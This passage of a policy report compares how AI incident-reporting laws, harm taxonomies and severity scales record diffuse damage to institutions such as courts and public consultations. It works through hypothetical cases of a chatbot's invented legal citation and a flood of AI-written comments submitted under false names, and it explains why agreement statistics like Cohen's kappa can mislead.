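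The statute measures harm in deaths, injuries and dollars of property damage, so the wording makes no difference for most institutional harm. A thousand spoiled consultations would count as zero harm under the statute, whether they were treated as one incident or as a thousand.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, in place of an earlier version's threshold of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. New York sets a stricter reporting deadline than California. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must report within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

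Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and The Paypers describes it as similar. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls a first for a state law. Auditors don't have to wait for an incident, so they could notice that a developer has no way to detect mass impersonation. But they will probably examine the developer's promises about catastrophic risks, which need not cover public consultations.

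### Assessing elections without an incident

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, even if nothing has gone wrong. The assessment must cover risks that come from a service's design or from the way people use it, expressly including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Companies must also consider intentional manipulation, such as the use of fake or automated accounts. They must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find.

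The EU's Digital Services Act is the only law discussed here that requires companies to assess harm to elections even if nobody is killed or injured, no right is breached and no money is lost. As in Hazel-Atlas, regulators can act without measuring how far a deception worked, so they don't have to show that anyone changed their vote. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok to investigate whether it had properly assessed and reduced risks to elections.

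The drawback is that companies decide how to measure the risks. In the first large set of assessments, published in late 2024, they generally rated each risk's likelihood and severity, described their countermeasures, and judged how much risk remained. Any figures they gave were mostly counts of their own activity, such as posts removed or fake accounts closed. Civil society groups complained in 2025 that the reports contained too little data to show whether the countermeasures worked.

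Removal counts are hard to interpret as evidence about an election. If a platform closes one million fake accounts one year and two million the next, it may have twice as many fake accounts or be twice as good at finding them. Either way, the count does not show how many voters believed something false. An assessment could measure the harm more closely by reporting how many people saw a fake video before its removal and how many of them still believed it a week later, though this would require a survey as well as the platform's own records.

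### The case for narrow duties and for wide ones

Lawmakers have good reasons to keep reporting duties narrow. A company can usually find out whether somebody died, and a regulator can check the answer. There is no comparable test for "harm to society." Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine for failing to report under the AI Act at €15 million or 3% of turnover. A company that could be fined this much for overlooking a decline in trust would have reason to report almost everything, and officials would then struggle to find the important reports.

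Broad reporting duties can also serve purposes other than safety. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, notes that since August 2023 China has required companies to report "illegal content" from generative AI to the government. The scope of that duty depends on what the government forbids people to write.

Mengesha and colleagues object that the AI Act's definition leaves out many harms that are serious by common-sense standards. Wei and Heim include damage to "the public interest" in their own description of incidents, and they argue for collecting reports from more kinds of people because knowledge of AI incidents may be spread among many of them. Their model is pesticide reporting, in which doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and state governments all share data on products that can harm both farm workers and distant consumers.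 There is also some evidence from generative AI cloud services, where a study cited by Sidhu and colleagues found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Wei and Heim also explain why a single reporting system rarely serves every purpose. Regulators want reports both to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible, but the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering what they know. Aviation partly separates the two aims. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, dispatchers, technicians and others.

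For institutional harm, the choice of who must report probably matters more than the breadth of the definition. The company behind a language model may see one customer asking for many letters about a solvent, which could be a legitimate campaign, but it cannot see that the letters later arrived under false names. The agency running the consultation has the letters, the names and perhaps the server logs. A narrow duty on agencies to report any consultation in which they find more than, say, 5% of comments to be false would be clear and easy to follow, and it would record something that none of the AI incident laws covers. An agency could avoid reporting by never checking, so the duty would have to include checking a sample of comments.

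### The flood of comments under each law

Suppose the student exposes the 10,000 comments, a newspaper names the model that wrote them, and the model's developer reads the story. Assume also that the developer is large enough for all the AI laws to apply, and that any postponed or future duties under those laws are already in force. For the European laws, assume the agency is in an EU country, and for the American laws, in the state concerned.

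| Law | Must anyone report the flood? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | A general-purpose model that writes letters is not a high-risk system |
| AI Act, Article 55 and the code | Probably not | Damage to a consultation is not a listed harm, and made-up names may breach nobody's rights |
| California's SB 53 | No | No deaths, injuries or property damage, and no listed conduct by the model |
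| New York's RAISE Act | No | It uses California's definition |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Almost certainly not | It is similar to the other two state laws |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | No | It requires assessments, and the agency's website is not a very large platform |

The result under Article 55 could change if the sender had copied the names from a directory. The sender would then have used 10,000 real people's names without their permission, and EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. The developer might therefore have 15 days to report a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The report would cover the misuse of those people's names. The developer would have to mention the agency's summary of public opinion only as part of the chain of events, although the summary would be as wrong as before.

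The Digital Services Act would come closer to requiring a report if the sender had recruited supporters through fake accounts on a very large platform. The platform would have to consider that kind of manipulation in its next annual assessment, but it could do so in general terms without recording this particular flood.

Hazel-Atlas does not apply directly, because the agency is not a court. But Hartford had also deceived the Patent Office, an agency that relied on written submissions, and Black counted that deception as part of the fraud. An agency that followed his reasoning would discard the false comments and rewrite its summary, without first asking whether the comments had changed its mind about the solvent.

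## How harm taxonomies classify damage to institutions

After an event enters a database, researchers usually classify the harm it did using a harm taxonomy, a fixed set of categories. These categories limit what anyone can count later. If none of them fits damage to a court, a search will find litigants who lost money but not the damage to courts, however many court cases the database holds.

The AI Incident Database and an incident tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both use categories from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the CSET framework, which is based on discussions with other organisations and a year of labelling about 100 incidents from the database. Hoffmann and Frase left parts of the framework open so that others could adapt it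 to their own data.

A second hypothetical case helps compare the schemes. In a custody dispute, the father's lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents. The chatbot makes up a decision, which the lawyer believes is real and cites in a brief. The mother's lawyer spends six hours looking for the decision and bills the mother $1,800. The judge then strikes the brief and postpones the hearing by a month.

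### The four elements of an AI harm

Hoffmann and Frase define an AI harm as having four elements: an entity, a harm to that entity, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. An entity is a person, place or thing, and their examples include government agencies, so both the mother and the court could qualify. The harm can be an "event", which definitely happened, or an "issue", which did not happen but reasonably could have.

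A harm has a direct link to an AI system if it would not have occurred without the system's behaviour, even if the system was not the only cause. In 2017 a driverless metro train crashed into a wall in Delhi because staff had not set its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as AI harm. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's software had trouble recognising a jaywalker as a pedestrian.

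This test works well for the mother's $1,800 bill, since her lawyer would not have searched for a decision that nobody had cited, but it works badly for accumulative harm. Suppose lawyers in one state file 300 such briefs over two years, and judges stop trusting citations from lawyers they don't know. The distrust would exist even if any one of the briefs had not been filed, so a coder who labels incidents one at a time would find no direct link from any brief to the distrust.

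Hoffmann and Frase leave the definition of an AI system to whoever uses the framework. Their own version for the AI Incident Database excludes rule-based and statistical algorithms. For example, hospitals used an equation for decades that underestimated the risk of kidney disease in Black patients, but the harm does not count as AI harm under this version because the equation was not AI.

### Tangible and intangible harm

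Tangible harm is material, so an outsider can observe it and later verify with certainty whether it happened. A broken arm, a damaged car and a lost salary are tangible. Intangible harm either cannot be directly observed or has no material effect, though its causes and consequences may be visible. If a child watches a violent video and cries, an onlooker can see the video and the tears but not the distress itself, which could occur without tears.

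Each harm is classed as either tangible or intangible, but a single incident can cause both kinds. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families' debts were a tangible harm, while the bias of a model that treated a second nationality as a sign of fraud was an intangible one.

Hoffmann and Frase list "loss of trust or belief" as an example of intangible harm, along with psychological harm, suffering, and the theft of intellectual property. But loss of trust is not one of the five categories of intangible harm they suggest, which are detrimental content, bias, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and invasion of privacy. People who use the framework can add a category for trust.

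The version for the AI Incident Database has only three categories of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to civil liberties, rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these because they were common in the database, policymakers cared about them, and coders could judge them with enough certainty. Coders would have struggled to judge loss of trust with that certainty. It has no category of its own, so to record a loss of trust in a court, a coder would have to argue that it also harmed a right or a democratic norm.

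Another problem with the word "intangible" is that it covers both harms that nobody can observe and harms that are easy to observe but not material. The made-up decision in the custody case is of the second kind. Anyone with access to the court's file and a legal database can see the citation and confirm that the decision does not exist. The false names in the flooded consultation are just as easy to check. An analyst who discounts all intangible harm as subjective would discard these facts about procedural integrity along with guesses about the public mood.

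### Actual and potential harm

For tangible harms, the version for the AI Incident Database adds a "near-miss" level between events and issues. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the coder records a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, the coder records a near-miss, and if nobody is near the junction, the coder records an issue.

This version does not separate actual from potential harm when the harm is intangible. Hoffmann and Frase say this is because the line between the two is inherently less clear for intangible harms, and because the news reports in the database often lack the detail a coder would need to draw it.

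That choice makes sense for loss of trust, because coders can't tell from a newspaper story about one invented citation whether anybody trusts the court less, and they would have to guess. It makes less sense for false material in a procedure. Suppose a clerk catches one invented citation on the day a lawyer files it, while another ends up in a published judgment that later courts follow. A coder might label both as detrimental content. The label counts would then not show how often false law had reached a judgment, even though a reader could find out from the two judgments in minutes.

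### Who can suffer an intangible harm

The version for the AI Incident Database also requires that a tangible harm affect a specific and potentially identifiable entity, such as the victim of a deepfake scam. For an intangible harm, the entity only has to be "characterizable". Such an entity is usually a group whose members share an identity, such as their race or age, or an experience, such as a medical diagnosis or being present at the incident.

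One example is the group of people whose names suggest they are Black. A study of Google's advertising system found that it showed advertisements for criminal record checks more often on searches for those names. Another example is the group of people whose photographs developers used to train image generators. Neither example requires naming individual members of the group.

The lower threshold helps with what Smuha calls collective harm, because a coder can describe a group without finding each victim. It helps less with societal harm. Parents with cases before the custody judge are easy to characterise because they share an experience, but the people who rely on the courts in general include nearly everyone and so have no distinguishing characteristic. A coder could name the court as the entity, but would still need one of the three intangible categories to describe the harm.

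### Schemes with more room for institutions

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), built on the AIAAIC Repository, divides nine types of harm into 69 specific harms, several of which cover damage to institutions. More than 25 volunteers tested the categories by making over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. The "Political and Economic" type includes damage to political institutions and government services. Within it, "Institutional trust loss" covers both falling trust in public institutions and weakened checks and balances. Under human rights, "Loss of right to due process" covers a justice system that no longer treats people fairly, efficiently and effectively.

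The taxonomy also covers trust under reputational harm, but that category applies only when the change in how people see an organisation is "misleading or unfair". "Institutional trust loss" has no such condition. If judges signed opinions written by a chatbot without reading them and residents stopped trusting the court, a coder could record the lost trust as a harm to the institution, even though the court no longer deserved that trust. The category is also confusing because it combines trust with checks and balances, and either can weaken while the other stays strong.

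Abercrombie and colleagues let annotators record as many harms as they find in an incident and mark each as actual or potential. A harm is actual only if the public sources explicitly state that it occurred. This rule is reasonable for a lost salary, but the label for a loss of trust depends on whether a journalist happened to write that public confidence had fallen, which journalists can do without evidence.

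*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists possible victims separately from harms. The victims include courts and other public institutions, as well as abstractions such as justice systems, democratic norms and "epistemic foundations", meaning shared methods for finding the truth, such as peer review and journalism. Feinberg would object to counting peer review as a victim, on the grounds that it has no stake in anything. A separate list of victims is still useful, because a researcher could use it to find every case in which somebody damaged a court.

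The weakness is in the list of harms. Khan and Prithula designed its 66 or more types to be mutually exclusive, but the made-up decision could count as "Justice and Political System Harm", as manipulation of truth and knowledge, or as a failure of due process. They also describe "meta-harms", such as long delays, invisibility, and small harms that become severe when repeated across a population. These describe diffuse harm well, but they are treated as features of how harm spreads, not as harms themselves, so the 300 briefs would still have no entry of their own.

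### Schemes with less room

MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents from the AI Incident Database into 13 categories of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* bases ten of them on CSET's categories and adds psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm. Epistemic harm usually means damage to people's ability to know what is true, so false law in a court judgment could belong there. A language model reads the incident reports and rates the severity of each type of harm. MIT warns that these ratings apply to individual incidents and so miss diffuse harms that build up across many events. MIT gives the example of workers being displaced, but the warning also applies to judges gradually losing trust in citations.

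The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks described in published documents using two taxonomies, neither of which has a field for the victim. The domain taxonomy has seven subject areas, such as misinformation, malicious actors, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

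Microsoft has a template that product teams can use to decide which harms to prevent first. One category is "Erosion of social & democratic structures", which has two parts, "Manipulation" and "Social detriment". Teams rate each part low, moderate or high based on its severity, scale, probability and frequency. A completed example rates manipulation high and social detriment moderate. The template makes engineers think about democracy before they release a product, but because the category has only two parts, damage to a court, an election and a newspaper could all go in the same cell.

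In their study of incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues use "internal" codes for harm to an individual and "external" codes for harm to a population or institution. Erosion of due process is an external code in the human rights and civil liberties category, which contains 147 incidents. They gave the case of the handcuffed student both this code and an internal code for loss of rights and freedoms.

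In 112 of the 1,331 incidents, the reports did not support any internal code, but 110 of these still received an external one. Coders can therefore record damage to an institution or a population without first finding an injured individual, which few other schemes make so easy. Jiao and colleagues did not record who suffered each harm, but they suggest that future researchers do so and include institutions as an option.

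### One invented citation under eight schemes

The table applies each scheme's wording to the custody case. Trained coders might well choose differently for some entries. The case falls within the scope of the study by Jiao and colleagues because the delay affects a child.

| Scheme | Likely labels | What happens to the court |
|---|---|---|
| CSET framework | Financial loss; loss of trust, if the user has added that category | Can be a victim, as a government agency |
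| CSET version for the AI Incident Database | Financial loss; detrimental content | Mainly the setting |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Probably financial loss; perhaps epistemic harm | Disappears, unless a reader infers it from "epistemic" |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Misinformation; caused by AI, unintentionally, after deployment | Disappears |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Financial loss; information degradation; loss of right to due process; potential institutional trust loss | Victim |
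| Microsoft | Economic loss; social detriment | Disappears into "democratic structures" |
| Jiao and colleagues | Internal: perhaps none. External: erosion of due process | Victim, but the record does not identify it |
| Khan and Prithula | Justice and Political System Harm | Victim, as a public institution |

The mother's $1,800 is the easiest loss to classify, and most of the schemes have a label for it. The court's losses are the delayed hearing, the judge's time and the false entry in its file. Only some of the schemes cover these, and their labels would seldom help a researcher find other courts that were harmed. A search for "misinformation", for example, would return the made-up decision alongside false medical advice and fake celebrity videos.

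Where the court is only the setting, coders record it in the field for the sector in which the system operated. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 13 labelled incidents in public administration, of which 9 met CSET's definition of AI harm. In education, 6 of 15 did. These figures don't measure how many public bodies or schools were damaged, because a coder could choose the same sector for a cleaning robot that injured a clerk in the courthouse as for the made-up decision.

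The trust categories work worst for the most serious damage. If nobody had checked the citation and the judge had relied on it to award custody, nobody would have trusted the court any less, as with the undiscovered flood of comments. If the error came to light years later, a coder who dated the harm from the loss of trust would record it as starting when the court began to correct the error, rather than when the judge awarded custody.

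### Damage from AI that works as designed

The father's lawyer made an honest mistake, so the custody case involves no misuse. If he had known that the decision was fake, most of the labels in the table would stay the same. Hoffmann and Frase explicitly count harm from misuse, from users' mistakes and from systems that work as intended. The label from the MIT causal taxonomy would change from "unintentional" to "intentional". Jiao and colleagues also record how each harm came about, and their label would probably change from "hallucination" to "malicious use".

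Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, summarises Hartzog and Silbey as saying that in most instances AI erodes institutions while working exactly as intended. They don't think misuse is the main threat, and they deny that they are describing a neutral tool that somebody could turn against a court or a university. If they are right, a record that covered only misuse would miss most of the damage.

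They use "institution" for the shared norms of a field such as law, and "organisation" for a body such as a particular court. They argue that people sustain these norms by acting on them every day and teaching them to newcomers, and that the norms last only while people inside and outside the institution believe in its purpose and competence. In their account, institutions also need expertise, independence, and a hierarchy of roles that makes clear who is responsible for what.

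Hartzog and Silbey then turn to the "affordances" of AI, meaning the properties that invite people to use it in some ways and discourage others, as the shape of a coffee mug invites people to lift it. They argue that AI systems invite people to hand over their work, with three results:

- **Expertise declines.** People give skilled tasks to a machine that seems accurate, lose the skill, and then spend time repairing the machine's mistakes. The father's lawyer skipped his own research, and the mother's lawyer did six hours of repair work.
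- **Decisions lose their safeguards.** Automation removes the points at which people would have stopped to reflect or disagree, and it leaves moral choices to machines. An institution that stops arguing with itself also becomes worse at adapting.
- **People become isolated.** A clerk who asks a chatbot about a difficult case doesn't ask a colleague, and over time the office loses the relationships that make honest debate possible.

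In law, the main fear is a loss of accountability. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that the rule of law depends on human judgment expressed through reasons. A judge who adopts a machine's conclusion may be able to give reasons for it, but those reasons will not be why the judge decided the case.

Hartzog and Silbey also doubt that better rules could prevent the damage. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson have proposed that bureaucracies use AI only where people remain accountable, where staff can verify that it works, and where it does not make the bureaucracy less legitimate. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people who want to make money or finish a job quickly will weaken such rules. They add that AI substantially harms institutions even when people use it in the best possible way.

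### Perlman's question about the baseline

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. His main objection, in the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, is that every claim about destruction needs a baseline, and they never quite state theirs. They seem to compare institutions that use AI with ideal ones, where courts guarantee accountability and universities pursue the truth freely, though real courts and universities often fall short of this.

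Perlman says that the missing baseline leads Hartzog and Silbey to overstate some risks and overlook some benefits in discussing each institution. They admit that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time. He wants them to examine how serious those problems are and ask when AI might reduce them.

Legal advice is his clearest example. A chatbot may look poor next to a competent lawyer, but many people cannot get a lawyer, and their alternative is no help. He recommends "calibration" instead of "paralysis". Calibration means studying real institutions, judging different uses of AI separately, and looking for the most benefit with the least harm to institutions. He does not promise that things will go well, and he thinks predictions of utopia are as simplistic as predictions of death.

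Perlman disclosed that nearly all the points were his own and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped a great deal with the drafting. This is a good small test of the disagreement, though it does not affect whether his argument is sound. Hartzog and Silbey could say that he had handed over part of the thinking, since people often discover what they think by writing. Perlman could ask whether, without Claude, he would have written a better reply, the same reply more slowly, or none.

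### Testing the two arguments

A hypothetical example illustrates Perlman's point about baselines. Suppose 900 tenants without lawyers face eviction in a county court each year. Before chatbots, 300 of them filed a written defence. Now 600 do, and 30 of those defences cite decisions that don't exist. Compared with an ideal court in which every tenant has a good lawyer, those 30 defences are simply damage. But compared with the same court before chatbots, 300 more tenants have put their case in writing, and the clerks have 30 defences with false citations to catch.

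An incident database could record all 30 false citations, but it would record none of the extra defences, because a tenant filing a sound defence is not an incident. Similarly, every taxonomy in the table has categories for harms but none for benefits, so these taxonomies cannot show whether AI has left a court better or worse off overall.

The extra defences may not be a benefit either. AI as Normal Technology argues that AI's effects depend on how organisations and institutions respond, and its report on the legal industry warns that AI may make legal work cheaper without getting clients the results they want. If the 300 additional tenants lose their homes as often as before, they have gained little, and the court has twice as many defences to read.

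CSET's test for a direct link already includes a modest baseline, because it compares the outcome with what would have happened without the AI system. A tenant who would have filed nothing and lost might instead file a defence with a false citation and still lose. The tenant is probably no worse off, but the court is, because a clerk spent an hour looking for the cited decision. Perlman's comparison therefore gives different results for the person and the institution, and an analyst needs to make it separately for each.

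Hartzog and Silbey could fairly answer that filings are the wrong thing to count. They worry that the next generation of lawyers and judges may not be able to reason through a case, and a court's output could look healthy for years while that ability declined. Horwitz similarly calls the "compared to what" objection "somewhat beside the point". He suggests that Perlman is weighing ordinary harms against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing for precaution against a catastrophic and irreversible loss.

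Even a precautionary approach needs a baseline. A researcher could test young lawyers' reasoning at firms that adopted AI early and at similar firms that adopted it late. This would apply Perlman's question to the skills that Hartzog and Silbey want to protect. Horwitz thinks that respect for institutional roles was already collapsing before AI. He cites the *New York Times* in 2020, when news reporters protested against the paper's opinion editor and the publisher gave way. Without a comparison, a researcher could easily blame AI for a decline that began earlier.

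Hartzog and Silbey's broadest claim, that AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions, is much harder to test than their claims about skills, decisions and isolation. The claim gives no date, so it is compatible with almost any evidence. A court that works well after ten years of AI could still fail in the eleventh. No one has measured the damage from misuse and the damage from ordinary use in the same units, so it is also unproven that a record of misuse would miss *most* of the damage. It would certainly miss some, including all of the damage in the custody case.

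Such damage goes unrecorded mainly because coders can label only incidents, not because categories are missing. The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues has specific harms close to all three of the results that Hartzog and Silbey describe: loss of critical thinking, loss of an organisation's ability to make informed decisions, and isolation. Its definition of institutional trust loss even includes over-dependence on technology as a cause. But junior lawyers who gradually stop reading cases for themselves may not produce an incident to label for years. Extending a database from misuse to all AI harm would bring in the father's lawyer and his made-up decision, but would still leave out the junior lawyers.

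## How severity is scored

The labels in a harm taxonomy record only the kind of harm an incident caused, so researchers record how bad it was on a severity scale, an ordered set of levels from negligible to catastrophic. Each level needs an anchor, a description or number that defines the level for one kind of harm.

CSET's first taxonomy for the AI Incident Database used a single severity scale for every kind of harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, "severe" harm could mean the death or grave injury of a small number of people, or a significant disruption of political interests on a regional or national scale. Near misses also counted. Hoffmann and Frase left severity out of their 2023 framework and planned to add it once they had worked out how to measure it, especially for intangible harm.

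In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) added a severity scale to ten categories based on CSET's. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses this scale, which now covers 13 categories.

### The anchors

MIT FutureTech, a research group, published the full ten-category version for an expert survey that used the scale. The table shows three of the categories.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
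|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No impact to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | "Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression; undermining of democratic institutions |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions; authoritarian takeover |
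| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

A rater can check the first two kinds of harm against hospital and bank records, although a loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between levels 4 and 5. The anchors for democratic norms contain no numbers. "Election interference" could mean a fake phone message that reached 200 voters or a campaign that changed a national election result. Both would fit level 2, alongside a broken leg and a $10,000 theft, unless the rater decided the campaign had also undermined democratic institutions.

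Some of the anchors are also confusing. For human and civil rights, level 2, "Minor", covers "significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands". Level 1, "Negligible", covers slight harm, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* confirms that it also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A score of 1 for democratic norms may therefore mean that an incident did little damage or that no journalist looked for any.

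The ten-category version mentions trust only once, under toxic or malicious content rather than democratic norms, where the level 5 anchor includes a "global breakdown of truth and trust". The lower levels in that category cover offensive content, harmful misinformation, harassment, incitement to violence and mass radicalisation. A rater trying to record that judges in one state had stopped trusting citations would find no suitable level, because the only anchor that mentions trust describes its collapse worldwide. Such a case fits better in the newer category for epistemic harm.

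A rater using the ten-category scale would probably give the flood of 10,000 false comments a 1 for democratic norms, since one consultation is neither an election nor a widespread campaign. If the rater treats staff time as a financial loss, 333 hours cost about $8,300 at $25 an hour (level 1) or about $13,300 at $40 an hour (level 2). The incident's highest score could then depend on staff pay rather than on the agency's false summary of public opinion.

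### Ranks without distances

The five levels form an ordinal scale, so level 3 is worse than level 2, but the scale doesn't define how much worse. For financial loss, each step from level 2 to level 4 multiplies the minimum loss by 100. For democratic norms, there is no way to tell whether the step from election interference to voter suppression is larger or smaller than the step from voter suppression to an authoritarian takeover.

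Averages of ordinal scores can mislead because the numbers 1 to 5 show only the order of the levels, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Suppose one court has three incidents at level 2, while another has two at level 1 and one at level 4. Both courts average 2, but their averages might differ if the levels were numbered differently.

| Numbers given to levels 1, 2 and 4 | Average for the first court | Average for the second court |
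|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 1, 100 and 1,000,000 | 100 | 333,334 |

Depending on the numbers assigned to the levels, the two courts score as equally damaged, the first scores as worse off, or the second scores as far worse off. The median doesn't have this problem, because the middle incident is at level 2 in the first court and level 1 in the second whatever the numbers. But it ignores the second court's level 4 incident, which may matter most. A safer summary is the number of incidents at each level.

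Comparing levels across categories is harder still. Mylius wrote in 2025 that he did not assert "equivalence between harm levels across categories" and meant the scale to measure relative severity within each one. But some of the tracker's displays rely on such comparisons. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline* can chart incidents by "highest rating in any category", and the Initiative's *incident view* can list incidents caused by malicious actors "most severe first", using the same highest score. MIT FutureTech also told the experts in its survey to use the highest level when several types of harm were possible.

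Under that rule, a fraud that costs a bank $2 million ranks above interference in an election, and a $150 million loss ties with an authoritarian takeover. Nothing in Mylius's method supports these rankings. Users of the timeline can avoid the problem by filtering for one category at a time.

### The tracker's classifier

A language model assigns the severity scores for the tracker's roughly 1,600 incidents. In the version Mylius described in 2025, the software ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. The first run summarised the reports, identified the harms and classified the risk. The second rated the severity of each harm, using only the structured list of harms from the first. Mylius kept the original reports out of the second run because their commentary had contributed to wrong ratings.

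This separation stops an angry editorial from raising a score, but anything the first call omits is also missing from the second. If the first call lists a mother's legal bill but omits the false decision in the court's file, the second call has no harm to the court to rate. The software stores a short justification for every decision, so a researcher can at least find where the mistake happened.

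Mylius's spot checks suggested that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few were much further off, in some cases because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. Errors were more common in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones, as one would expect from the anchors. Two points is a large error on a five-level scale. For democratic norms, for example, election interference is two points below an authoritarian takeover.

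The tracker's website now makes the stronger claim that the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, citing an article that is still "forthcoming". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker's main page, says that a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed". The closest evidence is a pilot study from June 2026, which used a statistic called kappa to measure agreement.

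### Why 94% agreement can be weak

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether each one damaged a court. Both answer "no" for 90 and "yes" for four. They disagree about the other six, and each coder answers "yes" for three.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 4 | 3 |
| **First coder: no** | 3 | 90 |

The coders agree on 94% of incidents, which sounds excellent. But damage to courts is rare in this set, so two coders who guessed "no" nearly every time would also agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa, introduced by Jacob Cohen in 1960, corrects for this:

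κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder says "yes" to 7% of incidents and "no" to 93%. If they gave those answers at random, both would say "yes" to 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 of the incidents and "no" to 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649, so chance agreement is 0.8698. Observed agreement is 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.8698) ÷ (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

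If damage to courts were common, and the coders had agreed on 47 "yes" and 47 "no" answers, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. The actual kappa, which is lower, better reflects how well they agreed on the "yes" cases, which are the ones that matter. At least one coder found damage to a court in ten incidents, but both found it in only four.

Kappa is unstable for rare categories. If the second coder changed one of the four shared "yes" answers to "no", kappa would fall from 0.54 to 0.42. An analyst who cares about courts should therefore also publish the full two-by-two table, so that readers can see how few cases the figure depends on.

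High agreement with a low kappa also occurs in practice. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for chatbots that act as counsellors, compared a language model's severity scores with two experts' judgments of whether 100 conversations were harmful. Agreement was 78% to 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. All the conversations came from categories of unsafe behaviour, so most were probably judged harmful, which made agreement by chance likely.

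Weighted kappa suits severity scales better than unweighted kappa because it treats ratings of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 4. The usual "quadratic" version squares the distance between ratings, so a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. Its drawback is that it assumes the levels are evenly spaced.

The margin of error can also be wide. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks with one based on incidents. The agreement between them (weighted kappa) was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so it could have been due to chance.

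### How well two experts agree

The pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated each incident's severity in ten categories, giving 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings. The researchers compared ratings from eight language models, including the one the tracker was using at the time, with that consensus.

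The two reviewers' weighted kappa for severity was 0.31, which is "fair" by a common rule of thumb. They agreed more on how the EU AI Act would classify each incident's risk, with a kappa of 0.56. Several models matched or exceeded 0.31 on severity without any change to their instructions. The claim that the classifier is comparable to two experts therefore seems accurate, but the standard is low because the experts often disagreed.

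The comparison is also uneven because the pilot compared the models with a consensus but compared each reviewer with the other reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. A model that is also right 80% of the time would agree with a fully correct consensus on 80%. So if discussion brings the consensus closer to the truth, a model can agree with it more often than the reviewers agree with each other, without being more accurate than they are.

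The 100 pairs of ratings came from only ten incidents and covered all ten categories together. Perhaps only one or two of the incidents affected democratic norms, so the kappa of 0.31 is almost no evidence of how well anyone can score damage to an election or a court. The researchers plan a larger study, which could report kappa separately for each category.

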